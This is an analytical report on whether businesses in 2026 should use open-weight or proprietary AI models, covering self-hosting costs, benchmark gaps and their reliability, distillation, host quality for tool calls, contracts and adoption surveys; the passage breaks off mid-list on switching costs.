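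Some people do process enough tokens for self-hosting to pay. In Tom's Hardware's *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker describes using a $2,000 mini PC to read news stories around the clock and suggest ideas for articles. It processed 20 to 50 million tokens a day, which would have cost about $1,500 over two months with GPT-5.4 mini. The machine wrote only 5 to 10 tokens a second, but nobody was waiting for the output. The saving depends on which paid model the machine replaces. At the autumn 2026 price of GPT-6 Luna, two months of mostly input tokens would cost little more than $200, so the machine would take about a year and a half to pay for itself instead of under three months.

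Coding is harder for small models. Stokel-Walker's attempts to run a coding agent locally went badly, and larger Qwen models got stuck in their own reasoning. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, reports that a professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months at a small software company. But Ellis does not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes repeats itself endlessly or makes things up. The cost should therefore include the time spent supervising it.

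Cheap hosts have also weakened the case for buying a graphics card. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) describes two years of using a pair of second-hand cards that cost £1,500. The best model on these cards, Qwen 3.8 27B, could do perhaps 70% of Hegghammer's agentic tasks, but it was hard to know in advance which ones. Hegghammer now uses a hosted DeepSeek model for almost everything. Running the largest open-weight models at home would require hardware costing £30,000 to £40,000.

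### When companies self-host anyway

Many companies have reasons other than price to self-host. Some are not allowed to send their data to anyone else. For Pegatron, keeping one developer's code in-house cost about $3,060 more over 28 days than Z.ai's service would have, including power and staff but not repairs. A bank might gladly pay that for its most sensitive work but be much less willing to pay it for every employee.

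Others self-host because no host offers the model they need. *Thomson* gives this as one of its reasons, because many recent models are not yet available through services meant for large companies and the team also has its own models to run. It acknowledges that a managed service may be cheaper overall, but considers dependence on one vendor a larger long-term risk because the vendor can raise its prices. This risk is smaller for a popular open-weight model, which many hosts sell.

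Self-hosting also removes sellers' per-minute and daily usage limits, though the company's own hardware then limits use. aistack's eight B300s could run sixteen sessions of Kimi K3 at once, so a seventeenth developer would have to wait or the company would have to rent another server.

A company that already owns chips for research or for training its own models can use them overnight, when they would otherwise be idle, to process a batch of documents for less than any host would charge. It has already paid for the hardware and the engineers, so the only extra cost is electricity. This holds even if the job alone could never justify buying the chips.

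Falconer recommends a host for most companies, and self-hosting only for those with AI at the core of their business and the scale and expertise to run it. Companies that self-host also take over the work of keeping the model safe, which a proprietary vendor would otherwise do. A company can start with an open model run by a host, measure its traffic for a few months, and move the same weights to its own machines if the volume is large and steady enough.

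## How far behind are open-weight models?

In November 2026, the best open-weight model scored 46 points on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best proprietary model scored 65. Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from a few weeks to a year and a half, with most of the recent ones between four and ten months.

### Points and months

A buyer can measure the gap in score or in time. The score gap is the difference between the best proprietary and open-weight models on a given day. The time lag is how long ago a proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared the two in June 2026 using Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, nine points below Claude Fable 5's 60, and GPT-5.4 had reached 51 3.4 months earlier.

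How many points a lag amounts to depends on how fast the proprietary leaders improve:

score gap ≈ lag in months × points the leaders gain per month

If the leaders gain two points a month and open-weight models are six months behind, the score gap is 12 points. If the leaders speed up to four points a month and the lag shrinks to four months, the score gap grows to 16 points. If nobody releases anything for three months, the score gap stays the same but the lag grows by three months.

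In July, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind the proprietary frontier and probably six. That lag is shorter than before, but Mowshowitz describes the months as "denser now", meaning that each one brings more progress.

### The standings in autumn 2026

The table uses the current version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. It averages nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Fable 5.2's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the open-weight scores from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* ("Comparison of Open-Weight Models"), both from November. The other scores are from late October.

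| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | proprietary | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | proprietary | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | proprietary | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | proprietary | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | open-weight | 31 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 13 points ahead of the next open-weight model. A company that cannot use it, perhaps because it is too large for the company's machines, is 32 points behind the leader instead of 19. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which had 36 points (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, "Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 goes live"). Tencent's Hy4 may be a little stronger than either, since it ranks second among large open-weight models on another index (Artificial Analysis,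 *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*).

Open-weight models do better in coding. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a model gets credit only for changes that the project's maintainers would probably accept. 杨 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, K3.1 Pro 25.5% and GPT-6 Luna 25.2%. The open-weight models have therefore caught up only with second-tier proprietary models, since Luna is the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family and Argon was sixth on the whole index. DeepSeek's result doesn't carry over to other work. V4.1 Flash was 18 points behind Argon overall in October, and FrontierCode makes up 15% of the index, so V4.1 Flash must have been more than 20 points behind on average on the other tests.

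On long office projects, the best open-weight models are strong but slow. K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase in July but took 83 turns per task, up from 54 for Kimi K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which improved most on work that requires repeated coding, tool use and debugging. K3.1 Pro averages 40 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scores six points higher and takes less than seven minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

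No proprietary model leads on everything. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested several new models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Factual reliability is a weaker area for open-weight models. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that in April they trailed proprietary models by more in this area than on the index as a whole. In July, K3 answered 46% of the questions on a factual test correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Out of 100 questions, K3 therefore got 46 right and about 28 wrong, and declined to answer about 26, so more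 than a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the autumn releases

When DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, it was about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning, as Taboga shows from scores published at the time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is an exaggeration, since by the next month DeepSeek was processing hundreds of billions of tokens a day, though part of that was free chat. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider K3 and GLM-5.3 much more useful because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

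In 2026, the gap on the Intelligence Index widened, narrowed and then widened again:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best proprietary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| mid-June (new version) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 16 |
| July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
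| 27 October (new version) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 19 |

The June scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the 23 October scores come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro in October, so a buyer who needed them was further behind than the table shows.

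K3 caused the biggest change. Fable 5, released in June, was the first proprietary model to reach 57 points on that version of the index, so K3 was only about a month behind by yaroslavvb's definition. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability.

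OpenAI released its proprietary model GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November Anthropic had released two more proprietary models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 raised the top score by seven points, but it costs $26.54 per task on the index, more than four times as much as Astra.

In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The article presented this forecast in a self-mocking tone and warned that a single index might mislead. In November the gap was wider than at any other point in the table.

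### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if its questions are public, because they may end up in the training data or a developer may train the model on similar ones to raise its score. Nathan Lambert suspects that open-weight developers do more of this than proprietary ones. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell and Google DeepMind, calls public benchmarks "a very poor measure" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026).

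The October change to the index is a good test of this suspicion, because the new version is the first made up mostly of tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the old version on 23 October, but 11 points behind on the new one four days later.

The earlier change had a similar effect. Neither model changed between April and June, but GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 points and Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43, which doubled the gap between them to 12 points.

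Harder tests can widen a gap without any cheating, because easy tests give all strong models similar scores. That can't be the whole explanation in October, because K3.1 Pro and Astra changed places. But Artificial Analysis also replaced some of the subjects, adding a test of scientific research on a computer and dropping a test of using long documents. Astra may be better at the new subjects.

Comparing lags avoids the problem of scale. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares them on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. The difference between the public and private results is the best evidence that public benchmarks understate the lag, by about four months. With so few benchmarks,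 however, some of that difference could be because the private ones cover harder or less common skills.

The two best-known estimates disagree in the same way. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, or seven points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, its estimate was four months, or eight points. CAISI reported that same month that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI averages over the best open-weight models since January, while CAISI tested one model on a different set of tasks.

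Any estimate of a single model's lag is rough. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. The proprietary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. At the upper end it would match the best proprietary models of that April, and at the lower end it would be weaker than GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier.

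### Unfamiliar and routine work

In early 2026, Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them not good enough at tasks unlike those in the training data ("out-of-distribution" tasks). A model can learn common kinds of coding from public code and automatic tests, but legal or medical work often depends on private records and expert judgement, which are harder to collect. In *What comes next with open models*, from the same period, Lambert estimates that open models have lagged by 6 to 18 months throughout their history and expects the gap to grow as proprietary laboratories move into such specialised fields.

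Results on hacking support this argument. Hacking requires long chains of steps through unfamiliar systems, and K3 did "significantly" worse at it than the newest proprietary models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 had shown the same weakness in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, six to seven months behind.

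That lag has shortened, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the same estimate.

A lag of this size can still mean a large difference in results. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were around seven months behind. If progress was steady, an open-weight model would have scored about 44% when the best proprietary one scored 80%.

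When K3 came out, it did well on routine business work, ranking first on workflows in business software and third on office tasks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The software workflows consist mostly of familiar steps. One such test, described in Artificial Analysis' methodology, has a model complete jobs in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and other common programs, and gives no credit if the model breaks a rule.

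The division between familiar and unfamiliar work explains only part of the gap. In the cancer study by Zhang and colleagues, specialised medical questions should have put open-weight models at a disadvantage, but GLM-5 did about as well as GPT-5.5 and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Lambert also made his argument before K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. It probably holds better for long tasks in which a model has to work out the steps itself than for questions it can answer in a single response.

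### How open-weight developers catch up

**Published methods** help every laboratory. Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report, fast code for parts of the model's calculation, and tools for running large numbers of agents (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). Z.ai or DeepSeek can use these instead of developing their own. Proprietary laboratories can use them too, so publication helps a developer that is behind catch up only if the leaders have already made the same discoveries in private.

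Open-weight developers also do original research. Moonshot says that K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computation as its earlier design. Epoch AI's data give some independent evidence of such gains. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two points of its score on the Capabilities Index, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training computation. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were considerably off. Developers of later models have an advantage in efficiency because they already know that a given level of capability is possible and which general approach leads to it.

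The third way is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce text similar to the rest. Laboratories routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes controversial when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

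In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations, according to an article on Kimi K2.6 by the software company Miraflow. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its accusation alone does not establish how much their models gained. Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent distillation claims because of the timeline and the limits of the technique, while others have found evidence for them. Mowshowitz considers K3 "somewhat distilled", and Lambert thinks distillation helps quality a little.

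Even a developer with millions of conversations would have trouble copying an agent's skill this way. A good answer to a mathematics question contains the whole solution, so the student can learn from it directly. But an agent has to respond to what happens, for example by running a command, reading the error message and trying something else. Records of a teacher's sessions mostly show situations the teacher got into, so once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has few examples of how to recover.

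Small differences in error rate add up over long tasks. K3's office tasks average 83 turns. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each turn would complete a task of that length 43% of the time, and an agent with a 0.5% chance would complete it 66% of the time.

Laboratories therefore train agents mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in a simulated workplace or software project, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful actions more likely. Lambert points out that these environments and their prompts are now the most valuable ingredients, and that a laboratory can hide them much more easily than its model's answers. A competitor who wants the same skill has to build its own environments and pay for the computation. K3's results on long office projects suggest that Moonshot did much of this work itself, but the model's weakness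 at hacking fits the distillation theory better, and The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason for it.

### What a lag costs the buyer

If an open-weight model can already do the job, a six-month lag hardly matters. A firm that sorts customer emails, for example, gains little from a model that can also design chips. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Lambert expects companies to look for an open model that is good enough for a particular task and then keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive.

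Now suppose that only proprietary models can do a certain job today, and that open-weight models will be able to do it in six months. The work is worth $50,000 a month to the company. The proprietary model costs $10,000 a month, and an equally good open-weight model would cost $3,000.

- If the company waits for the open-weight model, it gives up $40,000 a month, or $240,000 in total.
- If it starts with the proprietary model and switches after six months, it pays $42,000 more than if the open-weight model had been ready from the start, plus the cost of switching.

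The company should start now. A company pays this premium once if its needs stay the same, but keeps paying it for as long as open models lag behind if it always needs the newest abilities.

No model is yet reliable for some kinds of work. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on a test of questions about long professional documents, but it met all the requirements in only 33% of cases (Artificial Analysis). A buyer with work like that needs a person to check every result, whether the model is open-weight or proprietary.

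In security, how capable a model a buyer needs also depends on which models its attackers use. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. So a model six or seven months behind is already good enough for some serious attacks. A company that defends itself with the same model is as well equipped as attackers who use open-weight models, but less well equipped than attackers who have access to the newest proprietary ones.

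## What do buyers get from a proprietary service besides the model?

Even if an open-weight model matched the best proprietary one on every test, the buyer would receive only a set of files. Someone has to run the model, connect it to other software and take responsibility when something goes wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of this for their customers. A company that downloads weights has to do the work itself or pay someone else to do it.

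### The parts of a service

Taboga lists five things that a working service needs in addition to the model. A host can supply some of them:

| Part | What it does | Can a host supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | builds prompts, calls the model repeatedly, carries out its requests and handles failures | partly; harnesses from other developers also work with hosted models |
| Tools | let the model browse the web, run code or query a database | partly; customers connect their own databases and programs |
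| Search | finds current or private information and adds it to the prompt | partly; customers can buy web search separately |
| Serving capacity | provides the chips, memory and networks to answer quickly | yes, this is a host's main business |
| Commitments | cover uptime, security, data handling, legal compliance and support | mostly, by contract |

Search matters because a model contains no information about events after its training ended. It can't give today's price or the latest version of a regulation unless another system finds the text first. That system needs an index of the web or of the company's files, a way to rank the results, and computers fast enough to do this while the user waits.

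The harness can affect results as much as the model does. Shrivastava describes a case from Mozilla's research in which an outside developer's harness beat a laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding tasks, though that was a different test. A laboratory that makes both the model and the harness can fit them to each other. Within two months, the laboratory in Mozilla's case had adapted its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best outside harness.

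### Moonshot's pause in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions three days later. Requests over the previous 48 hours had brought its computing clusters close to their limit, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20): Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions* (2026). TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that Moonshot reserved all its available capacity for existing subscribers. The company planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added machines. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, links the shortage to China's difficulty obtaining AI chips.

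Once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, other companies could sell access to K3 on their own machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. Open weights can therefore make up for a developer's lack of chips, if hosts have enough suitable machines and the licence lets them sell access to the model. Anthropic can expand access to Claude only through its own capacity and that of its licensed partners.

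### Contracts and support

Banks, hospitals, law firms and public agencies often cannot buy a service unless the supplier documents how it handles data, allows audits, keeps the data in a particular country and accepts legal liability. Many also want an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone sues, for example over copyright. Taboga points out that a downloaded model file comes with none of this. The MIT licence, for example, excludes all warranties and liability.

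A host can sign a contract that covers most of these points. It can run a Chinese model on American or European machines so that the model's developer never receives the prompts, though some security concerns about foreign models remain. Indemnity is harder to offer because the host didn't train the model and often doesn't know what was in the training data. A buyer should check whether a host's indemnity covers the model's output or only the hosting service.

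Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists three assurances that closed services package by default:

- SOC 2, an outside audit of a company's security controls
- compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health data
- zero data retention, meaning that the supplier does not store what customers send

"By default" is too generous for the last of these, given Anthropic's usual 30-day storage for its Fable models.

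Companies also expect prompt support. The Linux Foundation's *The State of Open Source Software in 2025* reports that 71% of organisations expect a response within 12 hours when they pay for support for open source software in production, and 53% expect guarantees of long-term support. The survey covered software in general, but companies are unlikely to expect less for a model that answers their customers.

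Many buyers prefer a supplier they already know. For *The GenAI Divide*, a study from the MIT project NANDA, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations. They found that executives' most common criterion for choosing an AI product was trust in the vendor. One executive would rather wait for an existing partner to add AI than risk buying from a start-up. This preference does not always favour proprietary models, because a company may already have a contract with Amazon, which sells the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

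### User experience

An employee can start using a chat assistant within minutes, without help from the company's IT department. In a survey by Challapally and colleagues, employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription.

The software around a model can strongly affect how useful people find it. One lawyer in the study worked at a firm that had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but still used ChatGPT for drafting because it allowed repeated corrections, while the firm's tool produced rigid summaries. The tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. If so, most of the difference in quality came from the product around the model. This is only one person's experience, but it shows why a company can't expect employees to like an internal assistant just because it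 runs a strong model.

People who run models themselves have more to learn before they can start. Lee and colleagues found that a steep learning curve and fragmented software deterred users on the r/LocalLLaMA forum. They recommend that developers make each new model work with the community's usual tools on the day of release, so that volunteers don't have to spend time on repairs. A lack of documentation is a smaller problem, though 17% of the developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey complained about it.

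**Response speed** varies more between individual models and hosts than between open-weight and proprietary models as groups. At the speeds Taboga lists for July, a 1,000-token answer would take about 30 seconds from Kimi K3 (open-weight), 14 from Claude Fable 5 (proprietary) and 6 from GLM-5.2 (open-weight).

Buyers can also get a **subscription**, which has a fixed monthly price, so they don't have to think about tokens. Kimi memberships range from free to $199 a month, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The long office tasks in AA-Briefcase cost an average of $10.57 each with K3 at API prices, so $199 would pay for about 19 of them. A person who does more than that in a month would pay less with the $199 subscription, if its usage limits allow that much work.

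Taboga considers subscription terms more important commercially than token prices for coding agents. An employee with a Claude subscription may save the company nothing by using cheaper open-weight tokens for some tasks, because the company pays the same monthly fee either way.

### One model on different hosts

Agents depend on tool calls. To issue a refund, for example, a model might have to write the refund tool's name, an order number and an amount in a fixed format called a schema. If it leaves out the amount or writes it in the wrong place, the tool can't carry out the request.

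Many users of Kimi K2 complained to Moonshot AI about tool calls, so the company began testing the providers that host the model. *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the results of Moonshot's tests from 15 November 2025. Moonshot sent about 4,000 requests to each provider and measured the share of tool calls that followed the schema. The table shows some of the results for two versions of K2, along with those for vLLM and SGLang, free programs that companies use to run models on their own machines.

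| Provider or software | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| Chutes | 97% | 83% |
| vLLM | 76% | 87% |
| SGLang | 73% | 96% |
| AtlasCloud | 72% | 96% |
| Together AI | 72% | 85% |

A provider's result with one version does not reliably predict its result with the other. DeepInfra made no errors with K2 0905, but about one in eight of its calls with K2 Thinking was invalid.

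A good harness can send an invalid call back to the model for another attempt. If every attempt costs the same and has a 72% chance of being valid, the agent needs an average of 1.39 attempts per valid call (1 / 0.72). For the agent's work to cost the same, the host would have to charge 28% less per attempt than a host that produced no invalid calls. If the harness stopped at the first invalid call, the agent would complete a task with ten calls only 4% of the time (0.72 to the power of 10).

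Moonshot also checked whether the model called a tool in the same cases as it did on Moonshot's own API. It combined two rates into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. Language models' outputs are partly random, so even Moonshot's API scored about 84% against itself with K2 0905 and 76% with K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepted scores above 80% for K2 0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking. Most hosts passed, but Nebius scored 51% with K2 0905 and made half as many tool calls as Moonshot. Chutes scored 68% with K2 Thinking and made almost twice as many tool calls as Moonshot.

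Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it had an interest in finding faults. It also used its own service as the standard, so the F1 score measures agreement with Moonshot, which is not always correct. The schema test is more objective, and Moonshot published half of the requests so that others could repeat it. The results are a year old, and some hosts have probably fixed their errors since.

Most of the causes Moonshot names are ordinary engineering mistakes. Some hosts ran outdated software, and others did not use guided encoding, which blocks output that would break the schema. Moonshot's API corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them, and a host that skips this step can cause the model to make mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a similar problem to K2's chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Moonshot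 later corrected the file, but a company that had already downloaded K2 had to learn of the correction and replace its copy.

In April 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many poor results with K2 Thinking came from wrong settings, such as the one that controls how random the output is. The new tests include long mathematics problems, which can expose caching faults or quantisation damage that short questions miss. Moonshot concludes that the more open the weights become and the more companies run them, "the less controllable the quality becomes". Anthropic can insist that a licensed partner fix a faulty Claude service, but Moonshot can't withdraw weights that a host has already downloaded.

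A buyer can protect itself by testing each host on a sample of its own tool calls and restricting the gateway to the hosts that pass. Without that restriction, a gateway may switch hosts between requests for the same model.

### Iteration speed

A team that uses an API, whether for a proprietary model or a hosted open-weight one, can write a prompt and try it on real examples the same day. When the provider offers a better model, the team can test it by changing the model name in its requests. A team that runs its own model first has to find suitable hardware, install the software and check the results. Moonshot's full set of tests alone takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each.

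A delay can easily cost more than a year of cheaper tokens would save. Suppose a company can launch a product now with a proprietary model that costs $8,000 a month. An open-weight model would cost $2,000 a month, but the team needs another month to make it reliable. The table gives the company's earnings over the next twelve months, after model fees, for three levels of monthly earnings before fees:

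| Monthly earnings before fees | Launch now, proprietary | Launch a month later, open-weight | Launch now, switch after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $264,000 | $308,000 | $330,000 |
| $74,000 | $792,000 | $792,000 | $858,000 |
| $100,000 | $1,104,000 | $1,078,000 | $1,170,000 |

Launching now without switching and waiting for the cheaper model return the same amount if the product earns $74,000 a month. Between those two plans, the company should launch now if the product earns more than that and wait if it earns less. Launching now and switching later returns more than either, before counting the cost of the switch. If the product earns $100,000 a month, the company should switch if doing so costs less than $66,000. At $30,000 a month, the limit falls to $22,000, because waiting then returns more than launching without switching and is the plan to beat.

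The example assumes that the company never makes up the lost month, for instance because a competitor will replace the product on a fixed date. If the product will sell for just as long after a later launch, the delay costs much less.

Access to the model is also only a small part of most projects. In Challapally and colleagues' study, the fastest medium-sized companies took an average of 90 days from pilot to full use, and large companies took nine months or longer. Much of that time goes into connecting systems and changing how people work, which takes about as long with either kind of model. An extra month to prepare servers would seriously delay the faster companies, but large ones might be able to do it while other work continues.

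### When an API slows a team down

Buyers who depend on a seller can also lose time when its models become unavailable. Shrivastava reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for about 20 days after an American export-control order. A product that earned $100,000 a month and worked only with Fable 5 would have lost about $67,000, roughly as much as the company in the example could save on tokens in eleven months. A team with another model ready might have lost only a few hours. The order did not affect weights that companies had already downloaded.

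Retirements are more predictable, but when a seller withdraws a model, the team still has to adjust its prompts and repeat its tests on the replacement. If two engineers who each earn $150,000 a year spend two weeks on this, it costs about $11,500. With open weights, a company can run the same version for as long as it has suitable machines. Lee and colleagues found that people on r/LocalLLaMA valued this stability and had often turned to open models because they disliked sudden changes on commercial platforms.

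Being able to keep the same model version is a small advantage for many companies, because they want new models anyway. Customers on Vercel's gateway leave most models long before the seller retires them. Stability matters more to a hospital or a bank that has spent months validating one version.

Sellers also limit how much a customer can send per minute. Suppose a team wants to test a new prompt on 500 million tokens of old documents and its limit is 1 million tokens a minute. The test takes more than eight hours, so the team can try only one version per working day. It may be able to negotiate a higher limit or, if the model is open-weight, spread the work over several hosts.

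### From trial to production

In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the main results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
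| Same, small businesses | 53% | 54% |
| Same, large enterprises | 57% | 73% |

The last two rows cover professional developers only. The 51% and 63% are shares of developers, though some reports, including Shrivastava's, describe them as shares of organisations. Half of the developers used both kinds of model, which means many of them count in both columns.

Among all developers surveyed, the difference is smaller than 12 points because more of them use open models than closed ones. About 40% ran an open model in production (79% × 51%), and about 45% ran a closed one (71% × 63%).

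SlashData and Mozilla attribute the gap to the tools and services around open models. Developers complained more often about infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), deployment (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%) than about the models' performance (17%). Developers who had stopped using open models mostly cited integration, maintenance and operational complexity, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*.

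A hosting company could take over much of the infrastructure, maintenance and deployment work, so the survey describes the difficulties of self-hosting better than those of buying access to an open-weight model by the token.

SlashData also argues that a lack of money or expertise can't explain the gap, because large enterprises have more of both and still do little better than small businesses with open models. That makes sense, but missing tools aren't the only other possible explanation. Large companies may have stricter rules on Chinese models, or existing contracts that make a proprietary model easier to approve. Mozilla promotes open source AI, so its finding that open models reach production less often goes against its interests. That makes the finding easier to believe than Mozilla's explanation, which attributes little of the gap to the models themselves.

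### Where the 67% and 33% come from

Shrivastava's article on Mozilla's research also reports that AI projects reach production 67% of the time with help from an established vendor and 33% of the time when companies work alone. These figures come from a July 2025 study by Challapally and colleagues, which compared tools that companies developed with an outside partner and tools that they built themselves, not proprietary and open-weight models. A partner's tool may run an open-weight model, and a company's own tool may use GPT or Claude.

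The figures are weak evidence even for comparing buying with building. They come from interviews at 52 organisations, which reported their own results and defined success differently. Challapally and colleagues warn that companies that choose partners may also differ in skill or attitude to risk, so the partnership may not have caused the success.

The figures may not be success rates. Challapally and colleagues' table lists 66% and 33% under the heading "% of Deployments". These add up to 99%, so they may be the shares of successful projects that used each approach. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise data on this. Elsewhere they report that 20% of organisations piloted a task-specific AI tool and 5% reached production. That is one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot, which is lower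 than both supposed success rates.

Fortune (2025) added another mistake by writing that internal projects succeed one-third as often as partnerships, which would mean a success rate of about 22% instead of 33%. The study is some evidence that outside help is useful, but a company can also get such help with an open-weight model.

### Switching costs

Even a company that is satisfied with an open-weight alternative has to move its work to it. Taboga names several things that are hard to transfer:

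- **conversation history**, and the personalisation that an assistant has built on it
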